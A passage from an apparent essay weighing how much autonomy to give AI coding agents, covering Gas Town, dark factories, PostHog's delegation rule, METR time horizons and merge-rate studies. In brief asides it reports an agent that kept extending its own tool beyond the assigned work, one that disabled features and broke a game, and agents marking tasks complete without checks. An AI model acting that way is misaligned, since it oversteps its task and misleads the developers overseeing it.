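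But OpenAI's engineers kept control of much of the design. Progress was slow at first, and they had to break large goals into smaller blocks before agents could take on more. They also imposed a rigid architecture. Each business area has a fixed series of layers, code may depend on other layers in one direction only, and automatic checks reject anything else. Within those limits, agents can make their own choices. For example, they must validate incoming data but may use any library to do it. Lopopolo calls such structure an early prerequisite for working with agents, which is close to what Zechner and Deschryver recommend. The main difference is that OpenAI's engineers enforced the structure with automatic checks, so they didn't have to read each change.

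The agents also copied bad patterns that were already in the code. For a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". Later it wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents regularly search for violations. James Shore, whom Willison quotes, points out that if a team doubles its output and each piece of code takes as much work to maintain as before, its maintenance work doubles too, and that work continues after the burst of speed has passed. Five months is too short to test this, and Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how well such a codebase holds together over years.

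### Gas Town, its ladder and its end

Yegge went further than any of these builders in ignoring the code. In January 2026 he released Gas Town, a program that runs dozens of agents at once. He made it in 17 days and said he had never looked at any of its 75,000 lines of code. Klabnik's *How to think about Gas Town* describes it, without the odd vocabulary, as a list of bugs and feature requests that agents work through on their own.

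In Gas Town, the user talks to an agent called the Mayor, which divides and assigns the work but writes no code. Temporary workers called Polecats each do one task and disappear. The Witness helps workers that get stuck, and the Refinery merges the workers' changes and resolves conflicts. Gas Town saves every task and every agent's role in the project's version history, so it can end a session at any time and have a new one continue the work. Yegge accepts that some work will get lost. In a passage that the essay *Gas Town* quotes, he compares this to fish falling out of a barrel when there are always more fish.

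The launch post also contained a ladder of eight levels that programmers still use to compare their habits. Fowler lists them roughly as follows:

1. Little or no AI, perhaps code completion.
2. An agent in the code editor that asks permission before it runs anything.
3. The same agent with the permission prompts turned off.
4. An agent that fills most of the screen, while the developer looks only at the changes it makes.
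5. One agent in a terminal window. Changes scroll past, and the developer may or may not look.
6. Three to five agents in parallel.
7. Ten or more agents, managed by hand.
8. A program of the developer's own that manages the agents.

Yegge places the real break at level five, where the developer stops using the editor for good. After that, he says, developers move up the levels because they get bored waiting for one agent and start another. Yegge's ladder, which Osmani replaced with two axes, leaves out the size of the task, as do the five user roles.

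In *Gas Town's Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, Appleton treats Gas Town as a serious sketch of the future but a poor product. Appleton guesses that it cost Yegge between $2,000 and $5,000 a month, some of it spent on lost designs and on bugs that agents fixed repeatedly. Its parts overlapped confusingly because Yegge kept adding them as he needed them. Agents finished work so fast that design became the bottleneck. Yegge, the most extreme advocate of not reading code, agrees that users have to do a great deal of design and planning to keep the agents supplied with work, so even he doesn't expect the agents to decide what to build.

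Yegge had given up Gas Town by August 2026. In a passage quoted by Willison, he admits that he only used it to build itself. He says it worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 kept trying to do "just two more things" to Gas Town and never got round to other work. A system that depends on a model's habits can fail when the model changes, even if the new model is stronger. Yegge didn't return to reading code, though. In *Welcome to Gas City* (2026), he writes that he had already moved all his work to a successor to Gas Town by May.

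Maganti retreated further than Yegge, who had lost confidence in one tool. After finding large parts of his program that he didn't understand, Maganti lost confidence in handing over the design at all and took back every design decision.

### Dark factories

Some teams have removed people from the loop entirely. Dan Shapiro calls the top level of his scale of AI-assisted programming the dark factory, after plants where robots work with the lights off. The usual example is StrongDM, whose AI team began with three people in July 2025 and forbids humans to write or review code. McCarthy adds that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens has room for improvement.

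The team runs thousands of test scenarios an hour instead of relying on human review. Its software manages people's access to services such as Slack and Jira, so agents built imitations of those services that simulated users could work with safely. Another model then judges what fraction of the attempts would have satisfied a real user. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes being impressed by working demonstrations he saw three months after the team began, but he doubted that many businesses could afford some $20,000 a month per engineer. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that it is unclear who is responsible for the behaviour of security software that no person has reviewed, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this case.

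The most extreme example from late 2026 is Spawn, an online game whose players change the world by typing requests. According to Willison's summary of an account by its developer, Jacob Sansbury, agents running on Fable 5 and then 5.1 build the game, using over $3 million of tokens a month, about thirty times the payroll. They release changes every hour and can undo a bad one in 30 seconds. When the team had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review, it disabled the insecure features, and everything stopped working. Willison thinks the approach works surprisingly well for a game but has trouble imagining it where mistakes are more serious.

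Practitioners argued about this in July 2026 at a Thoughtworks retreat on the future of software development, where participants could repeat what they heard but not who said it. They disagreed about whether dark factories were real yet, but few defended line-by-line review. One session ended with the remark that nobody could cite hard data on how many real defects such review had caught. Review may still be useful, but its defenders have as little data to support it as the factory builders have for their approach.

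Several participants were replacing old business systems written in COBOL, a language from around 1960. They made the goal checkable by recording what the old system did in daily use, turning the records into tests and running both the old and new systems against them. If the tests conflicted with the written specification, they trusted the tests. One participant was willing to delegate almost anything, including the basic concepts of a system, but not the acceptance criteria.

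Another participant's team approved a plan at the start, left the agent alone and reviewed only the result. Their product was a tool for engineers, with clear inputs and outputs, and the participant said the same confidence would be much harder to justify for regulated payroll software. The invoicing service is closer to payroll, since a wrong VAT figure might go unnoticed until the tax authority checked.

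## The case for deciding task by task

Some developers think the right amount of autonomy depends on how easily someone can check the result and undo a mistake, so they reject both the six-request version and the one-line version as a general policy. They might leave an agent alone with the exchange-rate function and, on the same afternoon, approve every step of converting the old invoices.

### Two questions about each task

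Osmani calls deciding task by task "calibrated autonomy". He asks how quickly anyone would notice that the agent had gone wrong, how cleanly they could undo its work, and what would prove the work correct. He doesn't count a run as high autonomy if errors surface late, undoing them is painful, and the only evidence is the agent's own summary.

He also warns against judging a task by its name. An agent refactoring a payment engine, with strong tests, reviewing agents and a clean way to roll back, can be given more autonomy than one writing documentation that nobody can check against an authoritative source. The example depends heavily on the rollback, though, and restoring the old code doesn't recover money that a faulty version has already paid out.

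PostHog's *How much can you delegate to agents?* describes how one software company applies the same idea. Its engineers ask whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is cheap to undo:

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | The agent works alone (updating dependencies, adding tests) | The agent writes the code, but it must pass a safety check before release (a new SQL parser) |
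| **Hard to check** | The agent drafts and a person judges (making code more readable) | The agent only assists (changing the feature-flag engine) |

The engineer who rewrote the SQL parser barely read the new code, because he could check its output automatically. But every query at the company goes through the parser, so the team first ran the new version in shadow mode in production and then switched over in stages. The feature-flag engine, which controls which customers see which features, was harder to change because the work affected an assumption built indirectly into every flag, and a text search couldn't find all the places that relied on it. The engineer did the core migration by hand and gave agents the less critical work of copying the new logic into libraries for other programming languages.

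How much autonomy to give an agent also depends on how likely it is to make a mistake, as Böckeler advised, and *I still care about the code* (2025) notes that this likelihood depends partly on the AI setup. PostHog therefore goes too far in saying that the decision has nothing to do with the model. PostHog itself expects better models to take over some checks that now need human judgement.

As a shortcut, Holkeri (2026) suggests in *Five levels of AI coding agent autonomy* that an agent can probably do the work unwatched if a developer can describe "done" in one unambiguous sentence. The risk is that a sentence can seem unambiguous when it isn't. The one-line invoicing request, for example, leaves out which day's exchange rate applies.

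### The invoicing job, sorted

The six parts of the invoicing job come out differently:

| Part | Can someone check it easily? | Can they undo it cheaply? | Sensible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Money type | Yes, with small tests | Only until stored data depends on it | Fix the format, then let the agent write it |
| 2. Exchange-rate function | Yes, against known rates | Yes, before release | Leave the agent alone |
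| 3. Converting old invoices | Partly, by comparing totals | No, once new invoices build on the result | Rehearse on a copy; a person approves the real run |
| 4. Currency and VAT | Yes, for the accountant's ten cases | No, once customers have the invoices | The agent writes it; release in stages |
| 5. PDF | Only by looking | Yes, until it goes out | The agent drafts, a person judges |
| 6. Revenue report | Apparently | Yes, because it only reads data | Improve the check, then leave the agent alone |

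Two of the checks would miss some errors. In part 3, the total would stay the same even if the agent swapped the amounts on two invoices. In part 6, last year's reports must come out unchanged, but last year's invoices were all in pounds, so code that ignored the saved exchange rates would pass. To test the exchange rates, the developer needs an invented month of invoices in dollars and yen, with the correct total worked out by hand.

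A developer can also change where a task falls in the table. If part 3 is rehearsed on a copy, most mistakes in it do little harm, and a switch that turns on foreign currencies for only one friendly customer limits the damage from mistakes in part 4.

### How reliable must the agent be?

The choice between one request and six also depends on the developer's time. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the whole currency feature takes 20 minutes to specify and 60 to review, and a failed attempt takes 240 minutes to repair. If *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, the expected time in minutes is:

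20 + 60 + 240(1 − *p*) = 80 + 240(1 − *p*)

Each of the six pieces takes 10 minutes to specify and 10 to review. The agent fails on 20% of them, and each failure takes 15 minutes to repair:

6 × (10 + 10 + 0.2 × 15) = 138

The two approaches take the same time when 240(1 − *p*) = 58, so handing over the whole task saves time once *p* exceeds about 76%. Handing it over takes 104 minutes when *p* is 90% and 200 minutes when *p* is 50%. Review takes an hour either way. By handing over the whole task, the developer saves 40 minutes of writing specifications and 18 minutes of small repairs but risks one large repair. Because agents tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, *p* will usually be lower than the 80% assumed for each piece.

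*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a similar formula. It adds the model's working time, an expert's review time and, when the result isn't good enough, the time the expert needs to do the job. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out that the result depends largely on the assumed repair time. If GDPval's experts give the model one try and redo the whole task whenever it fails, they work only 1.12 times as fast as they would without it. In the invoicing example, the threshold would fall to 52% if repairing the whole feature took 120 minutes and rise to 88% if it took 480.

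*Counting the Bandages* also notes that GDPval assumes perfect review, as the calculation above does. Now suppose that the developer misses some failures, and that each missed failure takes 20 hours to put right later instead of the usual repair time. A reviewer facing the whole feature at once misses 20% of failures. The threshold then depends on how many failures the reviewer misses in the small pieces:

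| Cost of a missed failure | Share missed in small pieces | Expected time for six pieces | Whole task is faster above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 2% | 166 minutes | 80% |
| 20 hours | 10% | 280 minutes | 54% |
| 200 hours | 2% | 426 minutes | 87% |

If small reviews catch almost everything, the case for splitting gets stronger as missed failures do more damage. But if small reviews miss one failure in ten, the threshold falls, because six pieces produce more than one failure on average and reviewers can miss each one. This probably understates the case for splitting, since a hidden mistake in one piece will often do less damage than one in the whole design. Even so, splitting protects developers only if they review the pieces carefully.

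Two experiments have measured parts of this trade-off. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026), an extra AI reviewer added 5.6 seconds to each sound change and saved 8.8 seconds on each faulty one, so it saved time overall only if more than about 39% of changes were faulty. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues built a model that places checks where they minimise a person's expected total time, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. They tested it with 48 people supervising agents on tasks other than programming. People finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

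### Who decides what is checkable

The rule works only if developers correctly judge how easy a task is to check, and the revenue report shows how easily they can misjudge it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Willison used to treat a good readme and thorough tests as signs of a carefully made project. An agent can now produce both in half an hour, and he says he can't tell by looking whether a project was made with care, even when it is his own. He puts more trust in software that somebody has used every day for two weeks. That test is sensible for a personal tool, but testing an invoicing service this way would mean using it on real invoices for two weeks.

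Architecture is the hardest case because no test suite can show that next year's features will fit, and by the time one doesn't, other code and stored data depend on the choice. A developer who follows PostHog's rule would therefore personally decide the storage format, the date of conversion and the treatment of old invoices. The task-by-task view is close to Zechner's position on design, but it leaves agents much more of the coding.

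Rewriting code doesn't recall invoices that customers already have, even if the rewrite is as easy as advocates of one-shot delegation assume. Their argument is stronger when someone can write tests to supply the missing check, as the teams at the Thoughtworks retreat did when they replaced old business systems. Infrastructure as Code (2026) reports that sharing such tests also kept agents working in parallel from producing incompatible designs. But these tests record how an old system behaves, so they aren't available for a new design.

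### What developers at Microsoft would accept

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied how much autonomy professional developers would accept from AI. They emailed 8,000 developers at Microsoft and analysed written answers from 448. They asked where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models sorted the 1,535 resulting statements by the highest level of autonomy each person would tolerate. Two researchers recoded a sample, and their results closely matched the models'.

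Under the median answer, AI could produce the work, but a person had to approve it before it took effect. That level or a lower one accounted for 74% of the statements. Another 10% allowed AI to go ahead unless a person stopped it, and 16% allowed full automation.

How much autonomy developers wanted to give depended on the kind of work, roughly in line with the rule. For design and planning, the median developer wanted only suggestions, and developers described this work as consequential and hard to reverse. One wrote that misalignment there "can derail entire projects". Developers accepted more autonomy in testing, code review and security than in ordinary development. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest this is because checking is already part of such work.

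Other influences should not be part of the rule. Developers gave up less control over tasks they identified with and enjoyed. They were more willing to let AI decide without approval when a task was demanding, although a demanding task isn't necessarily easy to check. Developers with more AI experience or a higher tolerance for risk also accepted more autonomy. All the measured factors together, including the kind of work, explained only 7% of the variation in the main model. That rose to 49% when the model also accounted for differences between individuals. Wu and colleagues likewise found that autonomy in practice varied more between developers than between activities.

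The survey covers one company that is enthusiastic about AI, and it records how much autonomy people say they would accept, not how well it worked. It suggests that many developers choose the level of autonomy partly by temperament. This is a reason for a team to agree on a rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is right.

### Letting the level change with experience

A team can write down how much autonomy agents get for each kind of task. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), agents apply small dependency updates on their own, ask about ambiguities when building a refund feature, and wait for an approved plan before changing the login code. After a quarter without incident, the team revises the rule for dependency updates but keeps the one for login code.

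*Hedwig*, a coding agent presented in May 2026, has adjustable levels of oversight and tries to learn them from the developer's behaviour. Its creators first surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs slipping through review, and twelve about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones.

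Hedwig combines fixed prohibitions with a small statistical model that scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, how much other code it could affect and how often the developer has refused similar actions. The score determines whether the agent goes ahead silently, goes ahead and flags the action for later, or stops to ask. Each answer adjusts the model, so five approvals on a file of helper functions make later questions about that file less likely, while three refusals on an interface file make questions about that file more likely.

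The evaluation was small, with one run per condition and no real users. Hedwig and Claude Code each carried out the same two backend tasks, which involved 11 file changes. Hedwig had learned from the invented decisions of a cautious or a permissive developer, while Claude Code had the same preferences as written instructions. For the cautious developer, a language model judged that four changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked six times and caught all four. Claude Code asked twice and missed two changes to function signatures that it had been instructed to raise. For the permissive developer, no check-in was needed, but Hedwig still asked four times, while Claude Code never asked. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible, which is half of the rule.

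Other proposals would make agents earn their autonomy. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent moves up a level in a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded consent, but moves down automatically when quality drops. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, would let an agent hand back edits without step-by-step approval only if it proves each claim of completion or flags it as unproved. They examined 45 real sessions, all from one developer, and estimated that 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without a check after the last edit. Of the to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 58% had no check between the edit and the claim. Both figures count failed checks as checks, so the share of work without a passing check could be higher.

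Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, supports letting agents earn autonomy one type of action at a time but cautions that a good record may prove little. Hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords. Nine approvals out of ten is much weaker evidence than ninety out of a hundred, though the percentage is the same. A team also needs to reassess an agent after changing its model, prompt or harness. When failures are rare but serious, a team may never see enough cases to justify removing human oversight, even if every case so far has gone well.

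The same problem is worse in architecture. A firm decides only once how its software will store amounts of money, and may not learn for a year whether it decided well, so an agent has almost no chance to build a track record.

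## How the chance of success falls with the length of a task

The choice between one request and six depends largely on *p*, the agent's chance of getting the whole job right. With the times assumed for the invoicing feature, one request was faster only if *p* exceeded about 76%. The best-known evidence on how *p* changes with the size of a job comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

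### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates instead.

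The agent then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An automatic check marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look at runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR plots the success rates against the logarithm of human time and fits an S-shaped curve. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

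In March 2026 METR published the formula behind these readings. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Setting *p* to 80% gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a *β* of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A lower *β* flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons.

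A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times don't know the project, so the relevant figure for the invoicing service would be how long a new contractor needs, which could be much longer than the firm's own developer needs. However, METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, unlike most real jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

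### Why the estimates give out at 16 hours

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (quoted in *how to game the metr plot*). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

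The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. After an expansion in January 2026, METR had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. None took more than 30 hours, according to a summary titled *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. When an agent solves most of the long tasks, its 50% point depends on the few it still fails. METR has more often had to guess how long those tasks take people. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

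The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Longer tasks would help only partly. One contributor to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most work lasting 16 hours or more isn't fully self-contained, so a horizon measured on self-contained tasks would be less informative about it. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows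 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for example, its staff didn't consider any of them useful.

### Six steps at 80% each

A simple calculation shows why longer tasks might succeed less often. Suppose a job has six steps, the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, and the job succeeds only if every step does. If nobody checks the steps, the chance of success is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%.

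Now suppose the developer checks each step, catches a share *c* of the failures and has the agent retry each of those once. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, be among the failures caught, and succeed at the second. With *p* now standing for the chance of success on one step, the combined chance is:

p + (1 − p) × c × p

| What the developer does | Chance for one step | Chance for all six |
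|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 80% | 26% |
| Catches 70% of failures and retries each once | 91.2% | 58% |
| Catches every failure and retries each once | 96% | 78% |

Success here means the agent finishes without a person repairing anything. The earlier comparison of working times allowed repairs, so even a piece the agent failed to complete was eventually finished.

In this model, all of the improvement comes from the checks, since six unchecked requests do no better than one request for the same six steps. When the developer misses 30% of failures, about 35% of jobs end with at least one unnoticed mistake.

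The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, but in real software each step builds on the last, so one failure can cause others. It also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is reasonable if the agent made a chance mistake but not if it is incapable of doing the step.

### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in human time. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

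p = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord can also use the formula to predict stricter horizons from the 50% one. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 × *T*, the 90% horizon about a seventh of *T*, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

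In Ord's model, the chance of success depends only on the total length of the work, so an hour's work is equally likely to succeed as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. Splitting the work helps only if the developer checks the pieces and corrects them. Ord took the model's good fit as a sign that the agents of early 2025 recovered poorly from their own mistakes. People seemed to do better. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, when a constant failure rate would have reduced it to about 6%. Ord cautioned that this could also have come from averaging people of different ability.

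The ratio between the two horizons offers a test of the model:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life prediction | *T* | 0.32 × *T* | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

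Ord used the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered 0.25 close enough to his prediction, given the noise. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours and would put the ratio nearer 0.1. Every ratio is below the prediction, and the gap is widest for the newest model.

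### Hard tasks and long tasks

A low ratio means that agents fail more often on short tasks, and succeed more often on long ones, than the half-life curve predicts. One possible reason, which Ord mentioned in a footnote, is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Average success then falls to 80% at 20 minutes and to 50% at 91 minutes, which are almost exactly o3's figures. The average can therefore depart from the half-life curve even when the failure rate is constant within every task.

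By 2026 Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curve can't support this conclusion. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the same curve could have come from a mixture of constant failure rates or from failure rates that rise during a task.

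Zhao argues that repeated runs carry more information. If the failure rate is constant, four successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a four-hour task of the same kind. Requiring four successes out of four should therefore cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, the horizon was only divided by about 2.3. Runs of the same task have the same outcome more often than constant failure rates would allow, even if tasks differ in difficulty. Either agents become more likely to fail as they get further into a task, or human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Zhao says that telling which is true would require experiments on the same task at several lengths. Those experiments would also show how much splitting helps.

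The raw results make the second explanation plausible. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

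This reduces the value of retries. If half of the failures in the six-step job happen on steps the agent can never do, catching every failure and retrying it once raises the chance of finishing from 26% to only 49%, instead of 78%. The check is still useful because it shows the developer which step to do by hand or describe differently.

Shorter pieces also help less than the half-life predicts. If a developer cuts a task at GPT-5's 50% horizon into six 23-minute pieces, the agent would get each piece right 89% of the time under the half-life, but 81% under METR's formula with the *β* implied by GPT-5's two horizons. If every failure is caught and retried once, the whole task would succeed 93% of the time under the half-life and 81% under METR's formula, before any allowance for steps that the agent can never do. The longest task the developer could give GPT-5 in one request and still meet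 the 76% threshold is 54 minutes under the half-life, but only 33 minutes under METR's formula.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for agents than tasks that take humans 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again. This evidence suggests that a developer gains much more by dividing a five-hour job into half-hour pieces than by dividing those pieces into three-minute ones.

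Even METR's 80% horizons may be overestimates. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that hard tasks lower an agent's overall success rate more than easy ones raise it. After adjusting for this, the post estimates that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

The kind of work can matter more than either estimate suggests. In January 2026 METR noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. It also mentioned OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, on which a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, although better-paid jobs presumably take engineers longer.

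More recent figures come from OpenAI's own research work, described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, agents completed these shares of tasks without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the chance of success from 46% to 35%. It would have fallen to about 21% if doubling the length squared the chance of success. The kind of task made a larger difference than length did. OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

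In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to criticize the time horizon as a measure. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because he derives the projections from models' scores on a general index of benchmarks. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that an agent can't do at all. If these make up more than a fifth of the work at every length, the agent can't reach 80% success at any length. Still, a developer who used a horizon from METR's chart as a safe task length for real work would probably be disappointed.

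For the invoicing job, this suggests separating out the hard decisions instead of cutting the work into equal lengths. The curves describe separate tasks, not parts of one job that somebody has already thought through. Once the developer has chosen the money format and the conversion date, the remaining pieces may be easier than benchmark tasks of the same length. Six shorter pieces that each left those decisions open might be no easier than the original job.

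### A million tiny steps

The most extreme test of splitting tasks is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which presents a system called MAKER. The system was given the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.99% of moves right would still make about 105 mistakes.

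MAKER gives each move to a separate model call, which receives the current position and the rule for choosing the next move. It discards answers whose form suggests confusion, such as overlong ones, because several calls may share the error behind them. It then keeps asking until one answer is ahead of the others by a set number of votes, *k*. If each call is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is:

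1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each call is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises the chance to 99% and takes about four calls per move. Voting works because the system can correct each small error before the next move depends on it. This answers an objection raised in the paper, that dividing a task into many separate calls creates as many points at which it can fail.

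But the method requires knowing the steps beforehand. The Towers of Hanoi has a known procedure, so MAKER's designers could divide the task before the model made any moves. METR deliberately avoids tasks that are easy to divide this way. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that nobody could have foreseen at the start.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Two correct versions of the exchange-rate function would differ in almost every line, unlike two correct moves in the puzzle, which are identical. A developer could compare what the versions return for the same dates. On the question of how to store money, a vote would mostly show which option the model usually picks. If only 40% of calls give the right answer and the rest agree on a wrong one, a three-vote lead picks the right answer 23% of the time, which is worse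 than a single call. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, and extra votes wouldn't have helped with those either.

When every step follows a known rule, an ordinary program can usually do the whole job more cheaply. For example, a few lines of code can solve the Towers of Hanoi. MAKER's approach makes more sense when the steps come in a fixed order but each needs a little interpretation. If the invoicing firm wanted the currency and total from thousands of scanned foreign bills, it could run a model several times on each bill and choose the answer by vote.

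## Measured failure rates, from single fixes to systems that keep changing

METR's curves predict an agent's chance of success from the time a job would take a person. Other benchmarks measure success rates directly on particular kinds of work, from making a 25-line fix to updating a program through years of new requirements. These rates don't fall steadily as the agent gets more to decide. In October 2026 the best agent built 15 of 17 small programs from an empty folder, while the best success rate that autumn for adding a proposed feature to a large existing system was 14%. How much the request specifies and what code the agent starts from often matter more than the size of the job.

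### Single fixes in real projects

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of small jobs, gives an agent one reported problem from an open-source project and uses tests to decide whether its fix works. In SWE-bench Verified, a version that people screened for clear wording and fair tests, the median solution changes only 25 lines, according to *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the original tasks they sampled because the tests might reject a valid solution, according to *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026).

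Maintainers' decisions about pull requests are a less artificial measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,105 agent-written fixes for slow code that maintainers had merged or rejected. Maintainers have merged 53% to 69% of these fixes each month since May 2025. But a merge doesn't always mean somebody checked the code. The owner of one audio library opened a 19-line fix from Codex and merged it four minutes later, without a review or comment.

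Maintainers accept some kinds of agent work more often than others. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), they merged 84.0% of chores (routine upkeep), 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. This order roughly matches what developers told Huang and colleagues about which work suits agents, but maintainers may also be less strict about documentation. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found a similar pattern in Android projects, where translations and interface changes were accepted more often than features and restructuring. In iOS projects, the kind of work made little difference.

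These rates also depend heavily on which pull requests a study counts. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports an acceptance rate of 68.0% for GitHub's Copilot agent, while *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 45%. Both report higher rates for Codex, at 77.9% and 83% respectively. Both papers appeared in February 2026, so they describe agents older than most of those in the benchmarks below.

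A rejected pull request isn't necessarily wrong. For *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), two researchers read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes. The most common reason for rejection was that the fix was no longer relevant, for example because another pull request had dealt with the same problem. Only 5.6% were rejected because the fix was incorrect, and 2.6% because the approach was unsuitable.

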